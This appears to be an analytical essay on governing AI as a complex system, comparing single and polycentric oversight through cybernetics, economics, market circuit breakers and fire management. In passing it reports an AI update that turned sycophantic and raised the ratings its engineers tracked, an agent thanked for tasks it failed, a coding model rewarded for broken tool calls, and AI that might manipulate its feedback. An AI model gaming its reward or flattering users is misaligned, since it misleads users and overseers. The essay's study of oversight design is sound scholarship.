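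Paz wants regulators to stay involved. He wants them to map the incentives of everyone affected, simulate a rule before adopting it, plan from the outset for how to reverse it, and have the authority to change it when they see its effects. A body that watches outcomes and adjusts its rules in response is a controller in the engineering sense, so Paz is closer to Kolt and colleagues than his contrast between intervention and control suggests. They differ most on the danger of acting early. Paz warns that an early intervention can set a system on a course that is hard to correct with later rules.

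### Advice for organisations and for governments

Janssen (2025), in *Responsible governance of generative AI*, writes for organisations that use generative AI, including public agencies, rather than for regulators. Janssen argues that no single body has the power to govern the whole system, so managers should guide people's behaviour instead of trying to control it. Software suppliers, developers and users should be jointly accountable for the results. Because joint accountability could leave nobody with a reason to object, Janssen would make particular people responsible for particular public values and expect them to say no when necessary. Janssen also recommends that organisations reduce complexity before trying to govern it, and test their governance in a closed environment before using AI on real cases.

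Janssen believes that a few simple principles are enough to govern a complex system, and cites a comparison between organisations and a flock of birds. Simple rules do produce a flock, but nobody chose those rules to send the flock somewhere, so the comparison doesn't show that a manager can find simple rules that lead to the result she wants. The advice to reduce complexity is sounder because it doesn't depend on this comparison. For example, if a chatbot has no connection to a benefits agency's payment system, its mistakes can't directly change anyone's payments.

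LaForge and colleagues make recommendations to national governments, international organisations and researchers. They support a global observatory that would assess risks, keep a database of incidents and identify the measurements that should trigger action. They also propose that governments pay for shared computing centres so that smaller firms and countries can compete with the largest developers, and that rival powers set up hotlines and discuss shared risks in forums such as the G20. Finally, they want courts to be able to hold developers liable for harm. They call liability a negative feedback loop, because a company that has to pay for damage has a reason to cause less of it.

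LaForge and colleagues want some authority to reach across national borders, but they also warn that overly centralised arrangements could prevent healthy corrective feedback. The observatory they propose could be a network of regional offices. Many of these proposals depend little on the idea that AI is a complex system. An economist could defend liability and shared computing centres on grounds of incentives and competition alone. LaForge and colleagues themselves ask whether complexity thinking can lead to specific policies at all.

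In *Regulation fit-for-complexity*, a review for an engineering safety programme, Judge and Elahi also suggest combining central and local powers. A regulatory authority could set the direction and keep formal oversight, while independent bodies with practical knowledge handle some of the work. Judge and Elahi tell policymakers to accept that they will navigate complex systems rather than control them.

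### Does complex mean uncontrollable?

Prediction and control are different abilities. A textbook equation from population biology shows how far apart they can be:

next *x* = *r* × *x* × (1 − *x*)

Let *x* be the share of a website's posts that are automated spam, and let *r* be the strength of the spam's growth. The spam spreads quickly while it is rare and crowds itself out when it is common. At *r* = 3.9, two websites that start at 0.300 and 0.301 are at 0.58 and 0.36 after eleven rounds. Nobody could measure the starting share precisely enough to forecast it far ahead. But the share stays at or below 0.975 on both websites, and if an authority lowers *r* to 2.8, both settle at about 0.64. If it lowers *r* below 1, the spam dies out. The authority can therefore limit the spam without predicting the path of *x*, as long as it has a way to change *r*.

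AI training has the same mixture of order and surprise, since developers can forecast a model's overall loss but not all its abilities. Judge and Elahi describe a power cut that shows both the strength and the limits of this kind of control. When lightning triggered the cut in the United Kingdom in August 2019, the transmission network responded as its engineers had intended, and over a million customers lost power for about 45 minutes. But the worst disruption came from equipment outside the network that the grid's controls protected. The cut tripped the control systems on 60 commuter trains, half of which needed a technician to restart them, and train companies cancelled 371 services.

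In the spam equation, *r* also stays where the authority sets it. In practice, spammers would look for ways to push it back up, so Paz's warning about adaptation applies here. The hiring example suggests that limits on a final outcome are harder to get around than limits on the methods that produce it, but only if someone can measure that outcome. An authority that sees only the filter, or only the recommender, can't enforce a limit on who gets hired.

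A limit on the total may also miss the harm that matters most. Holding spam at 64% of posts does not protect the person who loses her savings to a spam post. Where a single failure could be catastrophic, an authority needs to prevent that particular failure, and keeping the average low does little to help.

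## Why do some writers expect many overseers to do better than one?

The case for many overseers comes partly from cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. In 1955 and 1956 Vincent Ostrom, later a co-author of the 1961 article on American cities, was a fellow at a research centre at Stanford. There he talked at length with Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and pioneer of cybernetics who later co-wrote the paper on the good regulator theorem. Lewis and Aligica (2024), in *The Ostroms on Self-Governance*, trace what Vincent and his wife Elinor took from Ashby. Vincent came to call Ashby's theory of adaptive behaviour "a basic foundation" of his own work.

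### Requisite variety

The Ostroms cited Ashby's law of requisite variety more than any other idea. It says that the number of responses available to a regulator limits what the regulator can achieve. Suppose a disturbance is equally likely to raise a chatbot's error rate by any whole number of points from 1 to 8. An overseer can do nothing or order a fix that lowers the rate by 4 points. Its best policy is to order the fix whenever the rise is above 4. The final rise is then 1, 2, 3 or 4 points, so the eight possible outcomes are reduced to four.

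No other policy can leave fewer. With two responses and eight disturbances, the overseer must use one of the responses for at least four disturbances, and those four lead to four different outcomes. In general,

number of outcomes ≥ number of disturbances ÷ number of responses

If the overseer could also order fixes worth 2 points and 1 point, and combine all three, it would have eight responses and could hold the rise at exactly 1 point every time. (Counting outcomes works whatever the probabilities are. They matter only when the law is written in terms of entropy.)

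The law has conditions that its users often leave out. It assumes that different disturbances lead to different outcomes when the response is the same. A thermostat can regulate a room with only two responses because nearly all of the countless ways the air can move produce the same temperature. The number of responses needed also depends on the goal, and two are enough if any rise of 4 points or less is acceptable. The overseer must also be able to tell the disturbances apart. If it can see only whether the rise is above 4 points, it can make use of only two responses, however many it has.

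In a 1995 paper, Elinor Ostrom applied Ashby's law to biological diversity and argued that those who govern an ecosystem need a range of actions that matches all the variety within it. Her claim is stronger than Ashby's law, since a forest varies in many ways that don't affect what its users want from it.

The law also doesn't determine how many overseers there should be. Suppose ten overseers watch the chatbot, and all of them order the 4-point fix when the rise is above 4. Given the same figures, either all of them act or none does. Together they still have only two responses, while a single authority with all three fixes has eight. The Ostroms therefore also had to claim that people who are free to write their own rules will write different ones. Elinor Ostrom found this among communities that managed fisheries, forests and irrigation systems successfully. It is less certain for AI, because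 small countries may copy a large country's rules, and a developer that sells everywhere has a reason to ask for uniform rules.

### An autopilot wired backwards

Having many possible responses does not help a regulator that pushes a system in the wrong direction. In 1962, Ashby asked whether a machine could correct this kind of error in itself.

Suppose a plane is 1 degree off course and its autopilot halves the deviation at each step, to 0.5 degrees and then 0.25. If a mechanic swaps two wires, the autopilot instead increases the deviation by half at each step, to 1.5 degrees, then 2.25, then about 3.4. A self-organizing autopilot, in Ashby's sense, would switch itself from enlarging errors to shrinking them.

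Ashby argued that no machine can do this. The autopilot follows a fixed rule that determines its next state from its present one, and the crossed wires are part of that rule. Running the rule for longer changes the plane's course but not the rule. For the rule to change, some factor must change, such as the position of a switch. Ashby called this factor alpha. If the autopilot's own state determined alpha, the switch would be another component of the autopilot, and one fixed rule would still describe the whole machine. So alpha has to act on the autopilot from outside.

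An engineer could add a second circuit that reverses the wires whenever the deviation has grown for three steps in a row. The plane would then recover, but the self-correcting system would now be the pair of circuits. A mechanic could also have wired the second circuit backwards, so that it reversed wires that were right. Ashby concluded that "the 'self' must be enlarged" to include alpha, and thought it would be better to let the phrase "self-organizing" die out.

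Cursor's coding model had a fault of this kind. Its training process didn't give broken tool calls a bad score, and more training would only have taught it to make more of them. The company's engineers fixed this by changing the reward. They were outside the training loop but inside the company, so Ashby's argument doesn't show that the correction has to come from an outside authority.

### Rules for changing rules

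Social arrangements can enlarge errors too. For example, a village might let its boats fish for as long as they like. When fish become scarce, the price rises, so crews stay out longer, as the rule allows, and make fish scarcer still.

The Ostroms distinguished three levels of rules. Operational rules cover everyday activity, such as when boats may go out. Collective-choice rules determine who can change the operational rules and how, perhaps by a two-thirds vote of boat owners. Constitutional rules determine who makes the collective-choice rules, including whether crew members who own no boat get a vote. When catches fall, the owners can meet and vote to close the bay for two months. The meeting lies outside the loop of fishing and selling, so it can serve as alpha, although the same villagers take part in both. The village can correct itself without an authority in the capital if it has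 a working way to change its rules and the freedom to use it.

Lewis and Aligica argue that the Ostroms needed several levels of rules for the reason Ashby gave. They think this also explains why the Ostroms welcomed *The Calculus of Consent*, a 1962 book by the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock, which separates everyday rules from the rules for choosing them. The evidence here is weaker than for requisite variety, which both Ostroms cited by name. The step from the autopilot to levels of rules seems to rest mainly on the similarity between the two arguments.

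### Who corrects the corrector?

If a few large owners can block every closure of the bay, the villagers need to change who has a vote. If the constitution prevents that, there is no higher level of rules to turn to. Lewis and Aligica accept that each new level has the same problem as the one below it. They answer that in a self-governing society the levels form a circle, because the people who live under the rules also choose and check those who make them. But Ashby's argument applies to the circle too, because it is also a system. If everyone in it makes the same mistake, nobody is left to correct it.

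Adding levels to a hierarchy protects people against neglect but not against a mistaken or captured body at the top. Suppose each level has a 10% chance of being faulty, independently of the others. If a faulty level merely does nothing, an error gets past three levels only 0.1% of the time. But a faulty level might leave errors in place and also reverse correct decisions. If each level can override the one below, the final decision is then wrong whenever the top level is faulty, which is 10% of the time, however many levels there are.

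If three equal overseers decide by majority, and each has the same 10% chance of a fault, the majority is wrong only 2.8% of the time, provided the faults are independent. If the faults all come from one shared test, the figure goes back to 10%. Independent faults are therefore a good reason to prefer several overseers to one more layer of supervision. Somebody still had to choose majority voting, so the regress of overseers who need overseeing hasn't disappeared, but it now ends in a rule simple enough for everyone to check.

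Unrestricted power to amend its own rules also tends to lead a group into paradox, inconsistency or incompleteness, according to the philosopher Peter Suber, whom Pitt, Mertzani and Ober (2025) cite in *Self-governing systems*. For instance, a village that can change anything by majority vote could vote that nobody may ever change a rule again. Pitt and colleagues would allow changes only within guardrails. The guardrails then need protection from the same vote, perhaps through a larger majority or a court that the village doesn't control.

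### What the advantages depend on

Supporters of polycentric governance usually begin with local knowledge. A hospital's nurses may be the first to notice that a system for summarising medical records confuses two drugs with similar names. But if only the developer can change the model, the nurses' knowledge is useful only when the hospital can switch the system off or get the developer to listen. The people with local knowledge also need to care about the harm. A town that depends on a developer for jobs may be lenient with it if most of the developer's users live elsewhere.

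Many centres can also try different rules at the same time. If each new rule has a 10% chance of working well, ten towns that each try a different one have about a 65% chance of finding at least one that does. The other towns benefit only if they can tell that it worked and are willing to copy it.

Deployment feedback makes the results of such experiments hard to interpret. A year-long trial works best if the AI system stays much the same throughout, but at Cursor's fastest pace, its model would go through about 1,750 versions in that time. The trials can also interfere with one another. If all ten towns use one chatbot, and the developer retrains it on everyone's reactions, a rule in one town changes the model that the other nine are testing.

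In their research on public services, the Ostroms also expected competition to correct errors. When providers compete for contracts and towns compete for residents, those that perform badly lose money. This only works if customers can recognise bad performance. The simulated customers in Kongsilp's work thanked an agent for requests it had failed to carry out, so they would have renewed its contract.

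The hope behind redundancy is that one overseer will catch what another misses. Suppose each of five overseers has a 60% chance of noticing that a model is dangerous and a 5% chance of raising a false alarm about a safe one. The results depend heavily on how many must agree before the developer has to stop.

| Who can stop the model | Chance of stopping a dangerous model | Chance of stopping a safe model |
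|---|---|---|
| A single authority | 60% | 5% |
| Any one of five overseers | 99% | 23% |
| Any three of five | 68% | 0.1% |
| Only all five together | 8% | almost zero |

Five overseers who must all agree before stopping a dangerous model are far worse at stopping it than one authority. These figures also depend on the five judging independently. If they all rely on the developer's own test results, they will probably all notice the danger or all miss it, and each arrangement will perform about as well as the single authority.

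Resistance to capture depends on similar details. Elinor Ostrom accepted that opportunists can take over any institution, but she thought that several centres of power at different scales give people more chances to put things right. Vincent Ostrom compared the American system of checks and balances with another of Ashby's results, the veto theorem. In his political version, if each part can veto the whole, the whole can operate only when every part agrees. If a company wants a rule that harms the public, needs the consent of five independent bodies, and has a 20% chance of winning over each, it will succeed about 0.03% of the time. But a good reform with a 90% chance at each body will pass only 59% of the time. Vetoes protect whatever rule is already in place, which is a drawback when AI systems change faster than the rules.

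### How such systems decay

A polycentric system can start well and deteriorate without an outside shock. *Empirical research on polycentric governance* (Baldwin and colleagues, 2023) proposes a framework for studying how these systems change over long periods. The framework traces how a system's results feed back into its working arrangements and its wider setting.

Unequal resources can start a feedback loop of this kind. A large developer can send lawyers to twenty public consultations, while a patients' group may be able to afford two. If the developer gets slightly better terms each time, it has more money to spend on the next round. Pitt and colleagues also mention the sociologist Robert Michels's iron law of oligarchy, the tendency of organisations, however democratic at first, to fall under the control of a few people who run them for their own benefit. Having many centres doesn't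 prevent this if the same few people hold seats on most of them.

Overseers may also wait for one another to act. Suppose any one of several agencies could deal with a fault by spending 10 units on an investigation, and each agency loses 30 units if nobody investigates. A lone agency would always investigate. When several agencies decide without consulting each other, game theorists look for an equilibrium, in which no agency can do better by investigating more or less often. An agency is indifferent between investigating and doing nothing when there is a one-in-three chance that all the others do nothing, because its expected loss from doing nothing (30 × 1/3 = 10) then equals the cost of investigating.

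In the volunteer's dilemma, adding overseers makes it more likely that nobody acts. With two agencies, each does nothing a third of the time, and the fault goes uninvestigated 11% of the time. With five, each does nothing 76% of the time, and the fault goes uninvestigated 25% of the time. With ten, it goes uninvestigated 30% of the time. The problem disappears if the agencies share a rule naming which one must act first, and that agency obeys it.

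Small adjustments can cause trouble over time. If each agency fits its rules to its neighbours' rules, the agencies may never make a change that works only when all of them make it together. As exceptions and agreements pile up, citizens may no longer know which body is responsible for a decision, or whom to vote out or take to court over it. The people who still understand the arrangement are likely to work for the firms that deal with it every day.

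Shared rules can also lose their authority. If two communities stop accepting the court that settles their disputes, they remain formally independent but lose their means of resolving them. Elinor Ostrom concluded from her work on natural resources that a community's self-governance was likely to last only within a wider polycentric system, with ways to make decisions and settle conflicts at several levels.

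### Polycentric proposals for AI

Many writers who want polycentric governance for AI start from disagreement about values and say little about control. In *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) reject the assumption that people would agree on a single ethics if they had enough time, information and reasoning ability. Most of them work at Google DeepMind, though they write in a personal capacity. They ask instead whether an AI system behaves appropriately in its setting, an idea they developed at greater length in 2024. A mildly offensive joke might be fine from a comedy-writing assistant but not from a technical support assistant. Developers who can't tell which setting their model is in have to choose behaviour that suits the least tolerant one, which makes the model bland everywhere.

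This resembles Ashby's law of requisite variety, although Leibo and colleagues don't cite him. Like that law, it shows a need for different behaviour but not for different decision-makers, since one company could train both assistants. The case for many centres depends on the further point that a company may not know what is appropriate in a particular school or religious community, or may have no right to decide it.

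Leibo and colleagues would divide the decisions among users, app developers, platforms and regulators. Communities could shape the systems they use, which would keep learning from people's approval and disapproval. But ChatGPT also learned from approval, through thumbs-up ratings. A community could teach its own chatbot to flatter its beliefs, and few members might complain. For powerful AI systems that manipulate the feedback they receive, Leibo and colleagues propose that designers build decentralised feedback that grows stronger under attack, but they don't explain how it would work.

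Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026), in *Positive Alignment*, apply similar ideas to AI systems that are meant to help people flourish as well as avoid harming them. They argue that a good life depends on local knowledge and personal trade-offs, so any central attempt to define it turns into paternalism or authoritarianism. Communities could instead write their own modules to adjust how a general model behaves. For example, a parent might buy a homeschooling module from an educational charity. Members who disliked their community's module could leave with a copy and change it.

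Some early versions exist. In one research design, small language models that each represent a community work alongside a large general model, and researchers can add a community without retraining the large model. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project recruited a demographically representative group of a thousand people to draft principles for a chatbot. The model trained on those principles showed less bias and did equally well on standard tests. OpenAI surveyed more than a thousand people around the world and changed some of its rules for model behaviour, but rejected proposals for custom political content and erotica because of the risks.

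These consultations spread influence without creating new centres of decision, because the companies could still refuse. A community's module is in the same position if it runs on a company's servers and the company can withdraw it. Communities have more independence with open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter, and Laukkonen and colleagues expect most experiments to use them. They also cite findings that may point to a technical limit: standard alignment training can narrow the range of answers a model gives and move it further from the range that people give, which would leave a module less variety to draw on.

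Pitt and colleagues imagine AI systems that help make the rules. In one example, software in a shared office learns from the workers' habits and proposes changes to the lighting and heating, which the workers can accept, modify or reject. Conflict is likely, since software designed to save energy might turn the heating off just as cold workers turn it on. The participants would agree on who can join, how to monitor compliance, how to appeal a penalty and how to change the rules.

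Pitt and colleagues ask whether such software would serve the people in the office or somebody outside it. If one supplier provided the software to a thousand offices, a single update could change how it negotiates in all of them on the same day. The offices would formally be a thousand separate centres of decision, but a large part of each decision would come from the supplier.

### One careless centre

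All three proposals are open to the objection that, for some harms, everyone's safety depends on the least careful centre. If a model could help somebody start an epidemic, restrictions in forty-nine countries would offer little protection once a fiftieth allowed its release.

Suppose each centre has a 1% chance per year of releasing such a model. The yearly chance of at least one release is then 1% with one centre, 9.6% with ten and about 40% with fifty. Ten such centres are therefore more likely to release one than a single authority with a 5% yearly chance of doing so.

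The danger depends on whether each overseer can permit a release or forbid one. Suppose each of five overseers has an independent 10% chance of wrongly approving a dangerous model. A developer that can ask all five and needs only one approval will get it 41% of the time, while one that needs all five approvals will get them 0.001% of the time. Overlapping vetoes can therefore be very safe, though they would also block many useful models. But a veto binds only the developers within its reach, so a country outside the arrangement can still release any model it likes.

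Leibo and colleagues offer a partial reply. The provider of the general model would maintain basic safety guardrails, and other developers would adapt the model's behaviour to their own settings. They also want institutions that monitor and punish, so that no person, company or AI system can gain overwhelming power. They admit that everyone benefits from protection against extinction, so each party is tempted to let others provide it. The guardrails can work while the provider runs the model on its own servers. Once people can download the weights, somebody can train the guardrails away, and punishment comes too late if the harm has already spread.

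Laukkonen and colleagues concede that safety alignment "can arguably survive some degree of centralized, top-down endeavor", and insist on many centres only for the question of how AI should help people flourish. That division works well for harms that nearly everyone recognises, such as help with biological weapons. It is harder to apply to sycophancy, which they treat as a failure to be avoided, because people disagree about where emotional support ends and flattery begins.

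The rules Pitt and colleagues describe could exclude a member that behaves badly, but exclusion has no effect on a developer that never joined.

A central body can be careless too. If fifty communities build on one company's model, a bad change to its guardrails reaches all fifty in the same update. They could protect themselves only if they could test the new version independently and keep using the old one.

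## What happened when other fields governed systems that react to their governers?

Central banks, stock exchanges, forest services, police departments and environmental treaties all govern people or ecosystems that respond to being governed. Some have done so for decades, and researchers have measured the results. Nobody designed these cases as experiments comparing one overseer with many, and other things usually changed at the same time, so each case supports narrower conclusions than its advocates tend to draw.

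### Inflation and the people who expect it

In the 1960s many economists believed that a government could reduce unemployment by accepting more inflation. They estimated this trade-off from past data, built it into large statistical models of the economy, and used the models to compare policies. Lucas argued in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976) that such models could forecast the next few quarters well and still be useless for choosing a policy, because people's behaviour in the old data depended on the old policy, and a new policy would change that behaviour.

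One of his examples is a seller who finds that her product's price is higher than she expected. If customers want more of it, she should produce more. If all prices are rising together, she gains nothing by producing more. She can't tell which has happened, so she credits her own market with a share of the surprise:

θ = τ² / (σ² + τ²)

τ² measures how much individual prices vary around the general price level, and σ² measures how much the general level varies around what people expect. With τ² = 4 and σ² = 1, θ is 0.8, and she treats a 10% surprise as an 8% improvement in her own market. If the government then tries to stimulate the economy with unpredictable bursts of inflation that raise σ² to 16, θ falls to 0.2, and she treats the same surprise as a 2% improvement. An economist who measured the trade-off in calm years would predict four times the effect the government gets. Steady inflation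 that she fully expects would have no effect on her output.

Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, removed ignorance from the argument. Their policymaker knows exactly how the economy works and wants what the public wants. She still does badly if she picks the best action at each moment, because people can predict that she will. In their model,

unemployment = natural rate + λ × (expected inflation − actual inflation)

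Suppose the natural rate is 5%, λ is 0.5, and the public's loss is unemployment plus 0.05 times the square of inflation. The policymaker's best choice is then 5% inflation, whatever people expect.

| People expect | She chooses | Unemployment | Public's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 5% | 5 |
| 0% | 5% | 2.5% | 3.75 |
| 5% | 5% | 5% | 6.25 |
| 5% | 0% | 7.5% | 7.5 |

A policymaker would like to create inflation when people expect none, but people know this and expect 5%. Once they do, refusing to inflate would push unemployment to 7.5%, so she delivers the 5%. Unemployment ends up where it started, but inflation is now 5%. A law that barred her from inflating would have left everyone better off. Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, stresses that the problem arises even in a society of identical households, where nobody's interests conflict.

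Kydland and Prescott also describe a government that estimates a model of the economy, uses it to set policy, and then re-estimates the model after people adjust. In most of their examples, the process settled on a policy that was best given people's current behaviour but worse than a good fixed rule. In others, it never settled, and attempts to stabilise the economy made it less stable. A company that retrains a model on data the model has influenced can fail in the same two ways.

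Kydland and Prescott concluded in 1977 that "there is no way control theory can be made applicable to economic planning" when people form rational expectations. That was too strong, since in 1980 they published a method that uses control theory to find the best plan for a government able to bind itself. Their argument is against leaving a controller free to reconsider, so they wanted simple rules that anyone could check. Except in emergencies, legislators would be able to change these rules only slowly, for instance through laws that take effect after two years.

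Neither they nor Lucas proposed more centres of decision. Lucas knew of no theoretical reason why a person or group with free discretion couldn't outperform every rule. But he argued that nobody could show from data that they would, because outsiders can predict how people will respond to a policy only when those people understand it.

Most rich countries bound themselves differently, by giving monetary policy to a central bank that politicians can't easily instruct. In 1993 Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers compared 16 of these countries using data from 1955 to 1988. Inflation averaged about 3% in Germany and Switzerland, which had the most independent central banks, and 7.6% in New Zealand and 8.5% in Spain, which had some of the least independent. Independence had no visible relation to growth or unemployment, so lower inflation appeared to have no downside.

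However, a comparison of sixteen countries can't settle whether central bank independence lowers inflation, because those countries chose their own institutions. Adam Posen argued in the 1990s that countries with a powerful financial industry opposed to inflation got both an independent bank and low inflation, and that the independence didn't cause the low inflation. Marta Campillo and Jeffrey Miron (1997) looked at a wider set of countries, took account of features such as openness to trade, and found that independence explained little. Alex Cukierman, Steven Webb and Bilin Neyapti (1992) found that legal independence went with low inflation only in industrial countries. In poorer countries, how often governments replaced the bank's governor was a better predictor of inflation. A 2010 analysis by Jeroen Klomp and Jakob de Haan, which pooled the published studies, found that journals had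 favoured positive results but that some real effect remained. Independence probably helps, but by less than the first comparisons suggested. Critics also object that it is undemocratic for unelected officials to make choices that favour savers over borrowers or the reverse.

This evidence is about whether to insulate a single authority from pressure, and it is of very little help in choosing between one authority and several. A central bank also has advantages that an AI authority would lack. Statisticians publish an inflation figure that nearly everyone accepts, the bank sets its main tool, an interest rate, itself, and inflation usually takes months to build.

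The problem of commitment carries over better to AI. Kydland and Prescott imagine a flood plain where the best outcome is that nobody builds. But if people do build there, the government's best course is to protect them with dams. Everybody knows this, so they build. An AI authority might similarly threaten to withdraw any model that fails a test. Once hospitals depend on the model, leaving it in service may do less harm than withdrawing it, and a developer who foresees this has a reason to spread its product quickly. *Time Consistency*, an introduction to the idea on Money and Banking, a blog by two economists, gives bank regulation as another example. A threat is weak if the authority will later want to abandon it, so the authority should make withdrawal practicable before anyone depends on the model.

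### Five seconds in the futures market

At 2:32 p.m. on 6 May 2010, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The E-mini is an electronically traded future on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The company's software aimed to sell at 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, with no limit on price or time.

Trading volume is a reasonable guide to how much a market can absorb, as long as it comes from people who want to hold what they buy. Marron (2010) explains in *Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash* that a company's selling raised volume, which made its software sell faster.

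Suppose everyone else trades 10,000 contracts a minute, so the software starts by selling 9% of that, or 900. If each contract it sells leads to five contracts of trading in all, as fast traders pass it on, the next minute's volume is 14,500 and the software sells 1,305. Its sales level off at about 1,640 a minute, nearly double the starting rate. If each contract leads to twelve contracts of trading, its sales keep growing, because each contract sold adds 1.08 contracts (9% of twelve) to the next minute's sales. These figures are invented, but the real software sold about 35,000 contracts in its first 13 minutes, or about 2,700 a minute.

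The CFTC, which oversees American futures markets, and the SEC, which oversees shares, published their account that autumn as *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). By 2:45:28 the E-mini had fallen 5.1%, and buyers' standing orders covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, under 1% of the number that morning. At that moment, software at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, where the E-mini trades, halted trading for five seconds to prevent a further cascade. When trading resumed, prices steadied, and over the next 23 minutes the E-mini rose 6.4%.

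*The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) used a record of every E-mini trade from 3 to 6 May, with the account behind it and the time to the second, to compare the same traders on three ordinary days and on the day of the crash. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, didn't start the fall, but they sped it up by taking the last contracts available at each price just before the price moved. On a calm day this habit makes prices move a few milliseconds earlier. On 6 May it used up the remaining orders in a market that was already short of buyers. Kirilenko and colleagues wanted to estimate what the habit costs everyone else but couldn't, because the CFTC closed academic access to the data after their first results came out.

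The case for the pause rests on a single event, and nobody knows what prices would have done without the pause. Still, the timing is striking and the mechanism is plausible: five seconds gave buyers a chance to place new orders before the remaining buy orders ran out. The Joint CFTC-SEC Advisory Committee concluded in its *Recommendations Regarding Regulation of Trading in Equity Securities* (2011) that the pause "worked effectively", but doubted that five seconds would have been enough if real bad news had driven the fall. In that case, firms might have switched off their trading programs until senior staff had reviewed them, leaving nobody to buy when the market reopened.

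The exchange had to delegate the decision to software in advance, because stopping the market two minutes later would have been useless. It could also see every E-mini order and stop all of them at once. Shares, by contrast, traded on many exchanges with no common pause, and many kept falling after the E-mini had started to recover. Between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., over 20,000 trades in more than 300 shares and funds took place at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels. The exchanges later agreed to cancel those trades.

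In June 2010 the SEC, the exchanges and FINRA, the American brokers' self-regulatory body, introduced a rule that if a large company's share price moved by 10% within five minutes, every exchange would stop trading the share for at least five minutes. A single mistaken trade could trigger this pause even if willing buyers were waiting, so the advisory committee recommended adding price bands, outside which nobody could trade, and stopping trading completely only if it didn't revive inside the band. Regulators adopted such bands and lowered the trigger for halting the whole market to a 7% fall in the S&P 500.

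These safeguards later interfered with one another. On the morning of 24 August 2015, the New York Stock Exchange's own protections delayed the start of trading in nearly half of the shares that exchange-traded funds held. According to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*, the funds' prices then went into free fall, which set off most of the day's 1,278 trading halts. Each rule worked as its designers intended, but the delays left traders without the share prices they needed to value the funds and keep their prices from falling far enough to trigger the halts.

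It is harder to establish whether anticipating a halt makes a fall worse, because a market-wide halt stops every comparable share at once and leaves only indirect comparisons. If traders fear that the market will close at 7%, they may rush to sell at 6%, which economists call the magnet effect. After the whole market halted four times in March 2020, the MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy observed that prices seemed to fall faster as they approached the trigger. Research by the exchanges' trade body, the World Federation of Exchanges, found the opposite, with traders holding back just before the halts and selling pressure easing afterwards. The trade body has an interest in a favourable result, but *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?*, which used detailed trading records, also found more buying of the worst-hit shares after reopening, even though prices were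 at first more volatile and trading was more expensive. On balance, the halts probably helped.

An AI developer's servers could impose automatic pauses, as the Chicago exchange did. For example, a recommender that changes every ten minutes could stop updating when some measured quantity leaves its usual range. Choosing that quantity is harder. A 5% price drop within minutes is clearly abnormal, whereas OpenAI's sycophantic update raised the ratings its engineers were watching. Markets also recover on their own during a pause because low prices attract buyers, but a paused chatbot stays as it was until somebody finds the fault, and nobody can cancel the advice it has already given.

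### Forests without small fires

In 1935 the US Forest Service told its crews to control every fire by 10 a.m. the day after someone reported it. In many dry pine forests of the American West, low fires used to burn through every few years or decades, killing brush and young trees but leaving the old trees standing. Once crews began putting these fires out, the brush and young trees stayed, and a later fire could climb them into the treetops. Worse fires justify more crews and equipment. People who trust the crews build houses in the woods, as Kydland and Prescott's householders did on the flood plain, which increases the pressure to put out every fire.

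Holling and Meffe (1996), in *Command and Control and the Pathology of Natural Resource Management*, saw the same pattern across fisheries, rangelands and rivers. When a manager succeeds in holding one quantity steady, the whole system becomes less able to absorb a shock, which makes later failure more likely. Their "Golden Rule" is that managers should "retain critical types and ranges of natural variation".

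Putting out fires can make the remaining ones more severe on average in two ways, and the first doesn't require fuel to build up. Suppose lightning starts 100 fires a year, 90 mild and 10 extreme, and crews put out 95% of the mild fires and half of the extreme ones. About 4.5 mild fires and 5 extreme ones escape, so more than half of the fires that burn are extreme, up from a tenth, even though suppression has halved the number of extreme fires. The second way is that suppression lets fuel build up, which makes more fires extreme. If 60 of the 100 fires become extreme and crews still put out half of those, 30 extreme fires escape each year, three times as many as if crews had never put out any fires.

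In *Fire suppression makes wildfires more severe* (2024), Mark Kreider and colleagues used a simulation to isolate the first effect. They found that over a human lifetime, it could matter more than either fuel build-up or climate change alone. Kimberley Davis and colleagues (2024) provided field evidence on fuel by pooling studies of western American forests where wildfire had later reached both treated and untreated land. Wildfires were 62% to 72% less severe where managers had set controlled fires, with or without thinning the trees first.

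The pattern doesn't hold for every forest. High-altitude lodgepole pine burned fiercely at intervals of a century or more long before anyone fought fires there, and in the shrublands of southern California people start so many fires that the land burns too often. Letting small fires burn everywhere would therefore repeat the Forest Service's mistake of applying one rule to different places. The Golden Rule is little help here, since it protects "critical" variation without specifying which variation is critical.

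In *The Pathology of Command and Control*, Cox (2016) tried to turn such warnings into a testable theory. He combined Holling and Meffe's account with those of James Scott and the anthropologist James Acheson, and diagrammed the links between their claims. In this theory, a powerful central body, advised by professionals with a standard method, simplifies a system it understands poorly and pursues one or two measurable outputs. The standard method fits some places badly and suppresses processes that the simple picture left out. When the system deteriorates, the managers apply more of the same treatment. Each link is a separate prediction, but the three works illustrate these predictions with examples of failure, so they can't show how often central management fails. Smallpox eradication is a well-known success of central management. Health workers suppressed every outbreak until none remained,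 and vaccination kept the number of vulnerable people from growing and fueling new outbreaks.

Cox accepts that some central control is unavoidable and may be desirable, and he points out that the central body needn't be a government. A company that serves one AI model to hundreds of millions of people and tunes it towards a few measured outputs fits his description at least as well as a regulator does.

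The first of the two fire effects applies to AI systems almost unchanged. Filters that catch easy misuse leave mostly hard cases, so a falling incident count doesn't mean the average incident is getting milder. The second effect depends on whether anything builds up. Blocked answers don't accumulate in a chatbot the way brush does in a forest, but users' trust might. If small errors become so rare that users stop checking, an eventual large error will go further before anyone notices it. This conjecture could be tested by measuring how often users check answers as a product improves.

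### Police patrols and farmers' canals

American reformers in the 1960s wanted to merge the many small police departments around each big city. In 1970 Elinor Ostrom and her students tested the idea in Indianapolis. They compared three suburbs that had their own small police departments with neighbouring districts that had similar residents but relied on the city's much larger force. They asked residents whether they had been victims of crime, how fast the police came and what the police did. The small departments did as well or better on most measures.

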